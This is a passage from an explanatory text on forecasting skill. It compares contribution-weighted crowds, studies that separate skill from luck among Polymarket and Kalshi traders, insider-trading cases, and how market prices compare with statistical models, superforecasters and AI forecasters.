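Both rankings leave out something a manager might care about, which is how much a person improves the group's forecast. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, propose measuring this directly. For each question that a person answered, they calculate the accuracy of the crowd's average forecast with that person included, and again with the person left out. The person's contribution is the average difference:

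contribution = average of (crowd's score with the person − crowd's score without the person)

Here a higher score is better, so a positive contribution means that the crowd is more accurate with the person than without.

A forecaster's contribution to a group can differ from their own accuracy because forecasters often rely on the same information. Atanasov describes a group of 20 equally skilled people in which 19 always agree and one sees things differently. Suppose the 19 say 70% and the other says 30% on a series of questions where the event happens half the time.

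| | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Average score | Average effect on the crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 19 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.001 worse |
| The twentieth person | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.015 better |

All 20 would tie on a leaderboard. But losing any one of the 19 would barely change the group's average, whereas the twentieth person pulls it towards the right answer of 50%.

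Budescu and Chen tested their measure on a public forecasting website where volunteers chose which events to predict. They started with 420 people who had each answered at least 10 of 104 questions, and kept only the 220 or so with positive contributions. The table compares this method with other ways of combining the forecasts, with the scores converted to the 0 to 2 Brier scale.

| Method | Brier score |
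|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 0.235 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 0.271 |
| All 420 people, equal weights | 0.325 |
| The 220 people with the best scores, weighted by score | 0.399 |
| All 420 people, weighted by score | 0.453 |

Giving more weight to people with better past scores did worse than weighting everyone equally, even though weighting by past accuracy had clearly helped in the Good Judgment Project. The results probably differ because the project adjusted scores for question difficulty and Budescu and Chen did not. On a site where people pick their own questions, someone can get an excellent unadjusted score by answering easy ones. Contribution avoids this problem because it compares each person with others on the same question. Some of its advantage in the table may come from adjusting for difficulty rather than from rewarding unusual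 information.

These results also used weights based on all the other questions, including later ones whose outcomes a real forecaster would not have known. Budescu and Chen then tested the method on 90 new questions, setting the weights from past results only. Contribution weighting scored 0.242, compared with 0.329 for a plain average, and was more accurate on 71 of the 90.

They found a clearer difference between accuracy and contribution among professional economists who forecast European inflation for the European Central Bank. Of the 76 people with at least ten forecasts, 15 scored worse than if they had given every range of inflation the same probability, yet on average these 15 improved the crowd's forecast. Some of them did badly at first and well later, or the reverse. These forecasters may have relied on signs that were informative only at certain times, when most of their colleagues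 were using other signs.

Contribution weighting has limits too. On economic growth, neither the plain average nor the weighted forecast beat equal probabilities, because the crowd had little knowledge to draw on. A person's contribution also depends on who else is in the group. If ten more people with the twentieth forecaster's view joined, each person with that view would contribute less, even though none had become less accurate.

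An LMSR market pays traders for improving its forecast, so their earnings reflect their contribution more than their accuracy. This may be another reason earnings are less stable than Brier scores, since a trader's opportunities to improve the price depend on what other traders have missed.

Budescu and Chen's measure gives equal credit to two people who report the same probabilities on the same questions, while a market mainly pays whoever trades first. A trader with modest earnings may therefore be an excellent forecaster who usually traded a few hours after others had moved the price.

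## Who earns the profits in real-money markets

People on Polymarket decide how much of their own money to bet, on questions ranging from elections to the next day's temperature in London. The Good Judgment Project's traders, by contrast, all started with the same amount of play money. A public blockchain records every Polymarket trade, so researchers can calculate what each account has won or lost. It is harder to tell which winners are skilled, because luck can outweigh skill even over hundreds of bets.

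### How many bets it takes

Suppose Nell wins 55% of her bets at even odds, while someone with no skill wins 50%. After n bets she expects to have 0.05n more wins than the unskilled person. The standard deviation of the unskilled person's number of wins is 0.5√n, so her expected lead, in standard deviations, is

0.05n / 0.5√n = 0.1√n

A standard test at the 5% level requires a lead of 1.96 standard deviations. Nell's expected result reaches that after about 380 bets, but she still has only a 50% chance of passing then, because half the time she will do worse than expected. She needs about 780 bets for an 80% chance.

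A one-sided test, which looks only for unusually good records, is slightly easier to pass. The table shows how often different traders would pass one.

| Even-odds bets | Wins needed | No skill (50%) | Nell (55%) | A better trader (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 100 | 59 | 4% | 24% | 62% |
| 400 | 217 | 5% | 64% | 99% |

These figures assume that the bets are independent and the same size. If a few large bets dominate the record, or many bets depend on the same election, it takes even longer.

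### Reversing the trades at random

Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung posted their working paper on skilled Polymarket accounts in April 2026. It covers $13.76 billion of trading by 1.72 million accounts from 2023 to 2025. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes their test, which they ran on each account separately:

1. Keep the event, market, size, price and time of every trade.
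2. For each event, choose at random whether to leave the account's trades alone or reverse them all, so that a purchase becomes a sale at the same price.
3. Add up the profit the account would have made.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and count how often the random version does at least as well as the real one.

Trades in the same event are reversed together because they often express one opinion, as when someone buys "Trump wins" and sells "Harris wins".

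Suppose Omar and Pia have each made $1,000 from ten events. Pia won $125 on nine of them and lost $125 on the other. Omar won $990 on one event, and on the other nine he won $10 five times and lost $10 four times. If each gain or loss could either stand or be reversed, there would be 1,024 possible combinations for each trader. Pia would have made $1,000 or more in 11 of them, or about 1%, and Omar in 256, or 25%.

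The researchers call an account a skilled winner if fewer than 5% of the random versions do as well, so Pia would qualify and Omar would not. They call other profitable accounts lucky winners. They treat market makers separately, identifying them by how they trade.

| Label | Share of accounts | Share of all gains |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% | Just over 30%, together with market makers |
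| Market makers | 0.1% | (included above) |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% | About 69% |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% | None |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% | None |

Skilled winners and market makers gained about four times as much per account as lucky winners, meaning those who did not pass the test. But there were so many lucky winners that they took more than two-thirds of the money. Gómez-Cram, whose team produced these figures, writes in City AM that the majority's losses fund the informed minority, but most of those losses went to the lucky winners.

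### How many of the skilled are lucky?

A 5% test passes up to 5% of people who have no skill. Five per cent of the 1.72 million accounts is 86,000, more than the 54,477 that the researchers call skilled. But the number expected to pass by luck is lower than 86,000, because many accounts traded on too few events to pass. With four events, there are only 16 ways to keep or reverse the trades, so even a perfect record has a 1 in 16 chance of arising by luck, which is above 5%. The main analysis requires at least ten events.

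The number of false positives therefore depends on how many accounts had traded enough. If 400,000 had, luck could explain up to 20,000 of the accounts classified as skilled winners, and it could explain all of them if about 1.1 million had.

The researchers also checked whether the label lasts by retesting accounts on events set aside at random. As mentioned earlier, 44% of accounts labeled skilled kept the label. Nechepurenko compares this with about 10% in published studies of mutual-fund managers.

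If all the accounts labeled skilled winners had just been lucky, only about 5% should have passed again. The 44% that did pass is good evidence that luck does not explain the whole group, but the size of the skilled part is uncertain because it depends on how often truly skilled accounts pass a second time. If they always do, and lucky accounts pass 5% of the time, about 41% of the original labels were right. If truly skilled accounts pass only half the time, about 87% were right.

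This result is weaker evidence that these accounts will keep winning. The researchers set events aside at random, so both sets come from the same period, and a method that worked throughout 2024 and then stopped working could pass the test on both. In the Good Judgment Project, too, people's rankings were much more stable across random halves of their questions than from one season to the next.

A trader who keeps the same betting habit can also appear to have lasting skill. Suppose Raj only buys contracts that cost 95 cents, and the events happen exactly 95% of the time. He has no advantage, but he has a 60% chance of winning all of his first ten bets. If he does, reversing any of them would have lost him money, so he would pass the test for skill. On ten new events he would again have a 60% chance of passing. After 100 events his chance falls to about 12%, because he will probably have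 had some of the rare large losses by then, but that is still more than double the 5% intended for traders without skill.

According to Nechepurenko, the researchers had not released their account labels or code as of May 2026. That makes it hard for outsiders to find out how many skilled winners trade like Raj.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "lucky"

The label "lucky winner" applies to every profitable account that fails the test, except market makers. Nell would fail it about three times in four after 100 even-odds bets, and would then count as lucky if she was in profit. So some of the 69% of gains that went to lucky winners must have gone to skilled people whose records were too short or too erratic to pass the test.

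Three accounts bet heavily on the removal of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro shortly before US forces captured him in January 2026. The researchers suspect that their owners had inside information, but the test classes the accounts as lucky winners because it "cannot identify skill from a single informed trade".

A more accurate name would be "winners whose profits could be luck". The 3.14% is the share of accounts with unusually consistent records, not an estimate of how many Polymarket users are skilled.

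### A test on world affairs

The Good Judgment Project asked about world affairs, but 42% of the markets in the Gómez-Cram study are about sport and 37% are about cryptocurrency. Nechepurenko points out that skill means different things in different markets. A basketball trader may profit by reading injury news quickly, and a cryptocurrency trader by watching large transfers. The platform-wide figure does not measure how many people are good at forecasting wars and elections.

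Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, ran a similar test on geopolitical contracts only. Polymarket often lists one question with several deadlines, such as whether the US will strike Iran by 28 February, by 31 March or by 31 December. They call such a set a ladder, and used it to measure separately the profit from predicting whether an event will happen and the profit from predicting when.

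Let π be the price of the contract with the latest deadline, and p the price of the one a trader buys. Then G = p/π is the market's estimate of the chance that the event meets the earlier deadline if it happens at all. For q contracts, the profit is

qG(Y − π) + qY(y − G)

Here Y is 1 if the event happens by the latest deadline, and y is 1 if it happens by the earlier one. Each is 0 otherwise. The first term is the profit from "whether", and the second is the profit from "when".

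One week before the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, the contract for that date cost 20 cents and the one for the end of the year cost 75 cents. Someone who spent $20 on 100 contracts for 28 February made a profit of $80. The same $20 spent on year-end contracts would have made about $7, so about $73 of the profit came from being right about the date, not just that there would be a strike.

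Fan and colleagues reversed each account's trades 2,000 times, one ladder at a time, and estimated how many accounts were skilled after allowing for luck.

| | Whether | When |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the 5% test, at least five ladders | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Estimated to be skilled, at least five ladders | 0.0% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Passed the 5% test, at least ten ladders | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| Estimated to be skilled, at least ten ladders | 1.6–1.7% | 7.0–10.7% |

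On "whether" questions, the kind closest to Tetlock's, about as many accounts passed as would by luck alone. The records are too short to rule out skill, since someone who is right 60% of the time gets five out of five only 8% of the time, compared with 3% for someone tossing a coin. A few accounts with more ladders seem to have skill.

Fan and colleagues also selected accounts on the earlier half of the ladders and tested them on the later half, which is a harder test than setting events aside at random. For "whether", 12.7% of the selected accounts passed the later test, compared with 6.4% of other accounts. For "when", the figures were 22.5% and 9.0%. Past results helped predict later ones, but most of the selected accounts failed the later test.

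Even the apparent skill at timing may not be forecasting. Accounts with significant timing profits and at least ten ladders did 62% of their trading volume through offers they had posted, compared with 36% for other accounts. Current prices combined with the recent purchases of accounts skilled at timing predicted whether an event would happen within three days no better than current prices alone. If these accounts had known the dates, their purchases should have improved the predictions.

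### Profits concentrated in a few accounts

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026), the other large study of Polymarket, analysed 588 million trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones tended to accept others' offers.

Most users lose money. The share was about 68% in the Gómez-Cram study and 70.8% in an earlier version of it, which Edelstein (2026) reported on.

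This concentration of profits is weak evidence of skill, because the amounts that people stake are just as unequal. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that the top 1% of Polymarket accounts make up 79.2% of financial participation. Suppose 1,000 people bet $10 each on separate coin tosses, and ten people bet $10,000 each. On average, 500 of the small bettors win a total of $5,000, and five of the large bettors win a total of $50,000. Those five are the top 1% of winners and take 91% of the winnings, even though nobody has any skill.

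| | Gómez-Cram and colleagues | Akey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2023 to 2025 | November 2022 to March 2026 |
| What they measure | Whether an account's trades were in the right direction more consistently than chance | How much each account earned and how it traded |
| Who gains | Skilled winners and market makers take just over 30% | The top 1% of winners take 76.5% |
| Persistence | 44% of skilled accounts keep the label on other events | Modest from month to month |
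| Inside information | 1,950 suspected accounts | Unlikely to explain the largest winners |

The figures on who gains don't conflict, because Akey and colleagues rank accounts by how much they won, while the sign-randomisation test depends on how consistently they won. If his one large bet had been big enough, Omar could be in the top 1% of winners and still fail the test. Pia would pass even if she bet only a few dollars at a time.

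The main disagreement is over whether persistent performance shows skill. Gómez-Cram and colleagues treat it as evidence that it does. Akey and colleagues warn that the modest persistence they find may come from sample selection, because people who lose money often stop trading, so accounts with results in consecutive months are not a random sample. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* makes a similar point about election markets. Traders whose first bet loses may leave, and those whose first bet wins have more money to continue, so experienced traders can look better than beginners even if they have learned nothing.

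This kind of selection explains the 44% less convincingly, because the researchers compared different events from the same accounts. The studies would be easier to reconcile if someone applied both measures to the same accounts and tested them on later events.

They also treat market making differently. Gómez-Cram and colleagues remove only 0.1% of accounts as market makers, but many ordinary users post offers too. This affects the sign-randomisation test, which reverses trades without changing their prices. Suppose the highest bid is 28 cents and the lowest ask is 31. Someone who accepts the ask buys at 31 cents. The reversed trade is a sale at 31, but a real seller who wanted to trade at once would have got only 28. The test therefore counts the cost of accepting offers as poor judgement and the benefit of posting them as skill.

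### Linked bets and the next week's profits

A trader can also look skilled by being right once about something that decides many markets. Suppose Sal bets on the Republican candidate in ten evenly matched contests on the same night, and Republicans win all ten because of a national swing. A test that treats the contests as independent puts the chance of this at 1 in 1,024. If the contests always went the same way, the chance would be 1 in 2. Reversing trades by event solves this problem only when the linked contracts belong to the same event.

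In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, a conference paper with data up to October 2026, Jia and Sun (2027) simulated traders to test how links between events affect attempts to identify the skilled ones. When they ignored the links, 12.5% to 39.4% of the traders they identified as skilled were not, depending on the setting. When they grouped linked events correctly and used a strict correction for testing many accounts, that share was at most 0.6%. In real data nobody knows exactly which events are linked, so this method will not work as well.

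The 2024 presidential election produced this problem on a large scale. According to the study of political markets, anyone who bought Trump contracts made money whether or not they had paid too much. A profit from that election therefore mostly shows which side a person took.

Jia and Sun then followed 1,101 accounts that traders would call "smart money" based on their records. The odds of making a profit in a given week were 2.63 times as high for accounts that had made one the week before. For example, if an account that made no profit last week had a 40% chance of making one this week, an account that did profit last week would have about a 64% chance.

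Much of the apparent persistence in results came from accounts that had stopped trading or had no change in profit. An account like this counts as unprofitable one week and will probably count as unprofitable again the next. Knowing whether an account had profited the week before improved the Brier score of the researchers' predictions from 0.499 to 0.461. When they left out accounts with no profit or loss in the previous week, the score improved only from 0.496 to 0.492.

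### Copying the leaders

Several websites now track profitable accounts so that others can copy their trades. Jia and Sun tried copying trades for eleven days in October 2026, using a program that monitored selected accounts and bought the same contracts within five minutes.

Their simulated account spent about $693 on 283 purchases and made $44. One bet on the price of the cryptocurrency ether earned $56, so without it the account would have lost about $12. A live account lost $3 on 20 purchases of about $1 each. The simulated result shows how one lucky bet can make a losing strategy look profitable, but both samples are far too small to show that copying never works.

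Traders who copy someone else's purchase often have to pay more, because the original buyer may have bought the cheapest contracts on offer. In the live test, 13 of the 20 purchases cost more than the original and only two cost less. The typical difference was one cent, which would halve the profit of a trader with a two-cent advantage.

A follower also can't easily copy a trader who earns money by posting offers. The trader profits by getting a good price, and a follower who buys at the next price up doesn't get that profit.

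### Profit from forecasting

Ivy, the overconfident trader in an earlier example, profits even though her forecast is less accurate than the price. A short formula explains how. Let q be the true chance, p the trader's forecast and m the price. If the trader buys contracts in proportion to p − m, the expected profit before costs is proportional to

(p − m)(q − m) = ½[(q − m)² − (q − p)²] + ½(p − m)²

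The part in square brackets is positive if the forecast is more accurate than the price. The last part depends only on how far apart the forecast and the price are. Ivy forecast 95% when the true chance was 70% and the price was 60 cents, so she gets −0.026 from the bracketed part and 0.061 from the last part.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) derives a general version of this result and adds a term for the cost of trading, which can wipe out a real advantage. On leaderboards that turn AI systems' forecasts into trades, every system lost money, including several that were more accurate than the market.

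Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a study by Joshua Della Vedova that separates picking the right side from getting a good price. In 222 million trades, ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but still lost money, while automated traders picked it about half the time and made $133 million. Among human traders, the ability to pick the right side was almost unrelated to the ability to get a good price.

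A win rate doesn't account for the prices a trader paid, so a trader can usually be right and still lose money. In Della Vedova's study, no type of trader picked winners more often than prices implied. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most profit comes from forecasting, but each type could still include a few good forecasters.

### Profit from posting offers

Kalshi provides clearer evidence on market making because its data identify who posted each offer (the maker) and who accepted it (the taker). In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 contracts that traded between 2021 and April 2025. The average return after fees was −9.6% for makers and −31.5% for takers.

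Both sides can have such large average losses, even though one side's loss is the other's gain, because these averages give every purchase the same weight, however much it cost. Suppose one person buys "yes" for 5 cents, another buys "no" for 95 cents, and the event happens 3% of the time. On average, the first loses 2 cents, a return of −40%, and the second gains 2 cents, a return of about +2%. The average of the two returns is −19%, although the gains and losses cancel out.

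Contracts that cost 10 cents or less did worst. Their buyers lost over 60% of their money, and takers bought more of them than makers did. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average. Posting offers therefore helps, but returns also depend on the contract's price.

Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, used 41.6 million Kalshi trades to find out why makers do well even against better-informed traders. They compared contracts about broad subjects, such as inflation or share indices, with contracts about a single person or company, where inside information is a greater danger. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, for instance, members of a student fraternity learned of Jeff Bezos's family plans and bet that he would not attend. The price of "yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30.

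Makers earned 1.91 cents a contract in markets about one person or company, compared with 0.82 cents in broad markets. The gap between buying and selling prices was too small to explain this. The money came mainly from takers who paid too much for "yes" on events that usually didn't happen. In the markets about one person or company, makers won on 63.4% of contracts, gaining about 16 cents on each win and losing about 23 cents on each loss.

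Bartlett and O'Hara point out that a maker can earn this money without forecasting any particular event better than the market, just by knowing that people tend to overpay for "yes". This overlaps with Tetlock's finding that ordinary forecasters in the tournament tended to expect too much change. But a program can sell "yes" in thousands of markets without knowing anything about the events, whereas a superforecaster has to judge each one.

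### Profit from speed and arbitrage

Some traders profit after an event has happened but before its market closes. According to ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), high-frequency traders exploit mispricing in this interval, and growing numbers of AI trading programs use news and market signals to forecast outcomes. Trading quickly on a published result may take great programming skill, but it doesn't require forecasting the event.

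Arbitrage, such as buying both "yes" and "no" for less than $1 in total, requires even less knowledge of the event. Ten such trades on ten events would pass the sign-randomisation test as easily as ten correct predictions, because reversing any of them turns a gain into a loss. Nechepurenko lists arbitrageurs among those who could count as skilled under the test, along with sports specialists, weather modellers and officials with secret information.

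### Profit from inside information

In April 2026, US prosecutors brought the first criminal case over insider trading in a prediction market. They charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information about the operation to capture Maduro. According to Nechepurenko, the soldier had helped plan the operation and made about $410,000 from thirteen trades. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) reports that in May 2026 prosecutors charged a Google engineer who had allegedly made $1.2 million by betting on the company's unpublished search rankings.

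Gómez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule to look for similar cases. They flagged accounts that opened within seven days before an event, traded only on that event, then stopped, and had at least $1,000 each in trading volume and profit. The 1,950 suspect accounts made a median profit of about $2,800 and roughly $29 million in total.

The suspects' trades predicted the final outcomes well, partly because accounts had to make money to be included, so most of them must have been on the winning side. Nechepurenko adds that a new user who places one lucky bet during an election, or a regular trader who opens a fresh account for privacy, would look the same as an insider. Nobody has reported how many of the 1,950 suspects had inside information.

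The rule also misses insiders who trade regularly. Nechepurenko cites a broader search by Mitts and Ofir, who estimated about $143 million in anomalous profit across more than 210,000 combinations of account and market. Unusual profit isn't proof either, because trading data can show that someone had an informational advantage but not whether they breached a duty to get or use it, as Macey and Enriques point out.

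Akey and colleagues found that inside information probably doesn't explain the largest winners' profits. An insider with one secret may make a few hundred thousand dollars, while a market maker can earn a cent or two on each of millions of contracts.

Macey and Enriques argue that the law should generally leave informed traders alone unless they break a confidence, because their trades make prices more accurate. That is a reasonable argument about how prices benefit the public, but an employer could still mistake an insider for a good forecaster.

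### Reading a profit leaderboard

A public ranking shows which accounts have made the most money, and a large group of top-ranked accounts probably contains more skilled traders than a random group of the same size. The Good Judgment Project found evidence of this in play-money markets, where top earners did well after moving to polls. But a real-money ranking also reflects traders' wealth, speed and choice of market.

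*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that one person may use several accounts and several people may share one. Using several accounts makes it easy to create an impressive record by luck. Someone who opens ten accounts and makes ten random even-odds bets from each has a 43% chance that at least one account will win eight or more of its bets. They can then show that account to an employer without mentioning the others.

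Ranking accounts by percentage return instead of total profit would reduce the advantage of wealth, but a person who made one lucky $10 bet could then rank above anyone who trades every day. Active traders also buy and sell the same contracts repeatedly, which raises their trading volume and makes their profit look small relative to that volume.

An employer using an applicant's trading record would need to see every account the applicant controls, with linked bets grouped together. It would also help to separate profits on offers the applicant posted from profits on offers the applicant accepted, and to check how much the applicant earned before the relevant news was public. Even a record that passed these checks could have taken hundreds of bets to build. Giving applicants the same few dozen questions and scoring their probabilities would be quicker.

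## How market prices compare with the best human and AI forecasters

Ranking people by profit is a poor way to find good forecasters, but someone who only wants a probability can use the market price instead. Researchers have compared prices with how often events happen and with forecasts from statistical models, superforecasters and, most recently, AI systems.

### A million resolved questions

In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues studied about one million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The questions covered twelve subject areas, with horizons from hours to years. Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money markets, Manifold is a play-money market, and Metaculus is a prediction poll.

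Overall calibration was very good, with events forecast at p% happening about p% of the time (Tabarrok, 2026, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*).

In a finer analysis, Dickerson and colleagues found systematic over- or underestimation in some highly consequential areas. Errors like these can cancel out when contracts are pooled. For example, if political contracts priced at 70 cents paid out 78% of the time and an equal number of sports contracts at the same price paid out 62% of the time, 70-cent contracts as a whole would look perfectly calibrated.

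*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyzed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration varies by subject. On Kalshi, the subject, the time remaining, the interaction between the two and trade size together explained 87.3% of the variation in calibration. The record for a given subject and time remaining is therefore a better guide to what a 70-cent price means than the record for the whole exchange.

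An earlier version of the PNAS study, *The knowability of the future*, reported that calibration appears early, when information is scarce, and suggested that the future may be "statistically knowable" sooner than people often assume. But early calibration doesn't require much knowledge, as Ann's constant 30% forecasts of rain showed. The published version makes the safer claim that the forecasts contain meaningful information.

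### What accuracy scores add

In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) calls calibration "kind of a dumb standard". His example is a sport with no draws. A market that gives every team a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. A market that gives one team in each game a 100% chance, and is right 99% of the time, is slightly miscalibrated but has a much better Brier score, 0.02 compared with 0.50 for the first market.

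Decker compared markets with other forecasts by Brier score. The markets consistently beat all of them except sports betting odds, which are also market prices. On geopolitics, they also beat ViEWS, a system from Uppsala University that forecasts deaths in combat. These comparisons are useful, but a statistical model of combat deaths is probably easier to beat than a team of superforecasters.

Decker also asked whether more money makes prices more accurate. Busier markets were not systematically more accurate, but people choose what to trade, so comparing busy and quiet markets can't isolate the effect of money. He instead used traders' lucky wins, which shift money between markets. Suppose two Polymarket traders take opposite sides of an evenly priced election contract, and one usually also bets on New York's weather and the other on basketball. The winner will probably spend some of the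 winnings on their usual subject, so the election result sends extra money to either weather or basketball markets more or less at random.

This extra money had no short-run effect on prices or accuracy. In the simple Kelly model, a trader who becomes richer pulls the price towards her own belief, so other traders on Polymarket seem to have offset that pull. Decker accepts that a market people expect to be large might still attract better forecasters, a possibility his method can't test.

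Weather is a harder test for markets because the public forecasts are already good. Kalshi lists contracts on ranges for the next day's highest temperature, such as 82–83°F, and their prices together imply a full forecast. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, used five years of these prices from seven US cities. After one hour of trading, the market's typical error was about 10% smaller than that of the National Blend of Models, the most accurate single public forecast. The market was more accurate in six of the seven cities.

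From one update to the next, the National Blend moved four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it, so traders weren't simply waiting for the next official forecast. This doesn't show that they had private information, because traders can combine several public forecasts, and a combination often beats each forecast in it.

### The 2024 US election

Market prices implied a higher chance of Donald Trump winning the 2024 election than the leading statistical models did, and critics attributed the difference to the kind of people who trade. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, by Harry Crane and Koleman Strumpf, examines the accuracy of the prices and the critics' explanation. Kalshi supplied the trading data. The table converts the Brier scores to the 0 to 2 scale.

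| Contests | Markets | Models based on polls |
|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national result | Kalshi, Polymarket, Betfair and UK bookmakers: 0.33 to 0.37; PredictIt: 0.44 | Silver Bulletin: 0.48; FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist*: 0.50 |
| Presidency, seven battleground states | Kalshi ahead of the models in every state | Behind Kalshi |
| Nineteen Senate races | Kalshi ahead of the models | Behind Kalshi |
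| Nine governor races | Kalshi ahead of Polymarket | No forecasts |
| 24 House districts | Kalshi: 0.48 | FiveThirtyEight: 0.38 |

Polymarket's scores were close to Kalshi's in every group.

The national result is limited evidence because it comes from a single event. The four best market scores correspond to a steady forecast of about 57% to 59% for Trump, while the models were close to 50%. If Kamala Harris had won, a forecast of 58% for Trump would have scored 0.67, worse than the 0.50 that a 50% forecast scores whoever wins. The battleground states add little independent evidence, since Trump won all seven.

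The House results suggest that market prices are weaker forecasts when little money is traded. Kalshi opened its House contracts six days before the election, and they attracted less than $250,000 in total. A trader who bet according to FiveThirtyEight's model would have made money on them, lost money on the presidential contracts and roughly broken even on the Senate contracts. In a similar test by Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), no election model beat the market on the main contract, but some beat it convincingly in less visible races. Skilled forecasters may therefore have their best chance of beating the market where it is too small for them to earn much.

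Critics were right that Kalshi's election traders did not resemble voters, since 86% were men and half were under 30. But Crane and Strumpf argue that this biases a price only if traders' forecasts also follow their politics. In their model, the bias is the gap between traders and voters multiplied by how much traders' beliefs depend on their political identity, with both weighted by money.

Data on where Kalshi's traders live suggest that local politics had little influence on most of the money bet. Trading volume came from areas that voted only 28% Republican, yet 60% of it went to Republican positions. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their areas voted.

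This fits the marginal trader hypothesis from the Iowa market, on a far larger scale. But the measure is rough, because a person's postcode doesn't reveal their vote, and the few Republicans in a Democratic city may be the ones who trade. In PredictIt's 2016 data, which include party registration, registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump, compared with 58% for registered Republicans. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract, which may have stopped traders who cared mainly about profit from dominating the price.

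### Overpriced long shots and optimism about personal goals

A market has a long-shot bias when contracts on unlikely events cost more than they are worth. This bias was severe among the cheapest Kalshi contracts. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, which uses 588 million Polymarket trades, shows that the size of the bias on Polymarket depends on how one calculates the average.

| How purchases count | Return on contracts below 10 cents | Return on contracts at 90 cents or more |
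|---|---|---|
| Every dollar equally | −19.4% | +0.8% |
| Every contract equally | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Every event equally | +4.1% | Positive |

The long-shot result changes sign because some events have many contracts. Suppose long shots lose 10% on average in an election with nine of them, and gain 20% in a football match with only one. The average over the ten contracts is a loss of 7%, but the average over the two events is a gain of 5%. The 19.4% loss is also uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero. Long shots made money in sport, but in politics and cryptocurrency they lost money whether the researchers counted dollars or contracts.

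Traders can profit by betting against overpriced long shots, but the gain is small relative to the cash these bets tie up, which could explain why the overpricing lasts.

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* casts some doubt on this explanation. Polymarket lets sellers in some events use the same collateral for several outcomes, so betting against long shots ties up less cash. Long-shot losses were no smaller in those events. The bias also does not come from a small group of especially bad traders. The 10% of accounts that had favoured long shots most made 26.6% of the next month's low-price purchases, but they lost money at about the same rate as other buyers. Experienced accounts and people who posted their own offers also lost money on long shots.

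Manifold's users can open markets on their own plans, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared 6,150 of these markets with markets on outside events. People succeeded 4.4 percentage points less often than final prices implied, while the gap for outside events was 0.9 points. Among markets at the same price, the difference between the two kinds was 2.2 points.

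The bias towards overpricing personal goals was absent when markets opened but emerged within a day of trading, even if the person who set the goal never traded, although psychologists would expect strangers to be more sceptical than that person. Traders lowered the prices of outside events towards the usual rate for such events, but barely did so for personal goals. They did not overprice outcomes that the person would dislike, such as falling ill.

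Prices in markets about the creator's own success or failure were corrected late, and the creator's orders supplied 38% of the eventual movement towards the right answer. In markets on outside events, creators supplied 9%. Adjusting prices for the known bias improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, because the prices were a poor guide to which cases would succeed and which would fail. Traders lacked information that only the creator had, and better general forecasting skill could not have supplied it. These are also tiny play-money markets, typically with nine traders besides the creator, so a bias this large would not necessarily appear in a heavily traded election contract.

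### Superforecasters against the price

The Good Judgment Project's elite crowds competed only against play-money markets. Mellers and Tetlock's company, Good Judgment Inc, says its superforecasters have since beaten real-money markets.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions better than markets did. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards betting that the Fed would stop raising rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, which turned out to be right.

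Good Judgment sells these forecasts, and it chose the examples after it knew the results. The September forecast is also weak evidence. A forecast of 100% scores 0 if the Fed cuts, and a price of 92 cents scores 0.013. Someone who always rounded such prices up to 100% would have a 43% chance of beating the market at ten meetings in a row, even if the true chance of a cut were 92% each time. The bank collapse is better evidence of judgement, because the superforecasters disagreed sharply with the market, but it is one episode. The Fed normally sets rates eight times a year, so it would take a long time to establish a lead from rate decisions alone.

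The *Financial Times* compared how superforecasters, an AI system and the market forecast Fed decisions from November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, and its written explanations listed market prices among its main sources.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers many more subjects. Some of its questions come from four public forecasting platforms, including play-money Manifold, and it shows forecasters the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the results with those prices. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for testing so many. The median superforecaster forecast and the AI system Cassi came closest.

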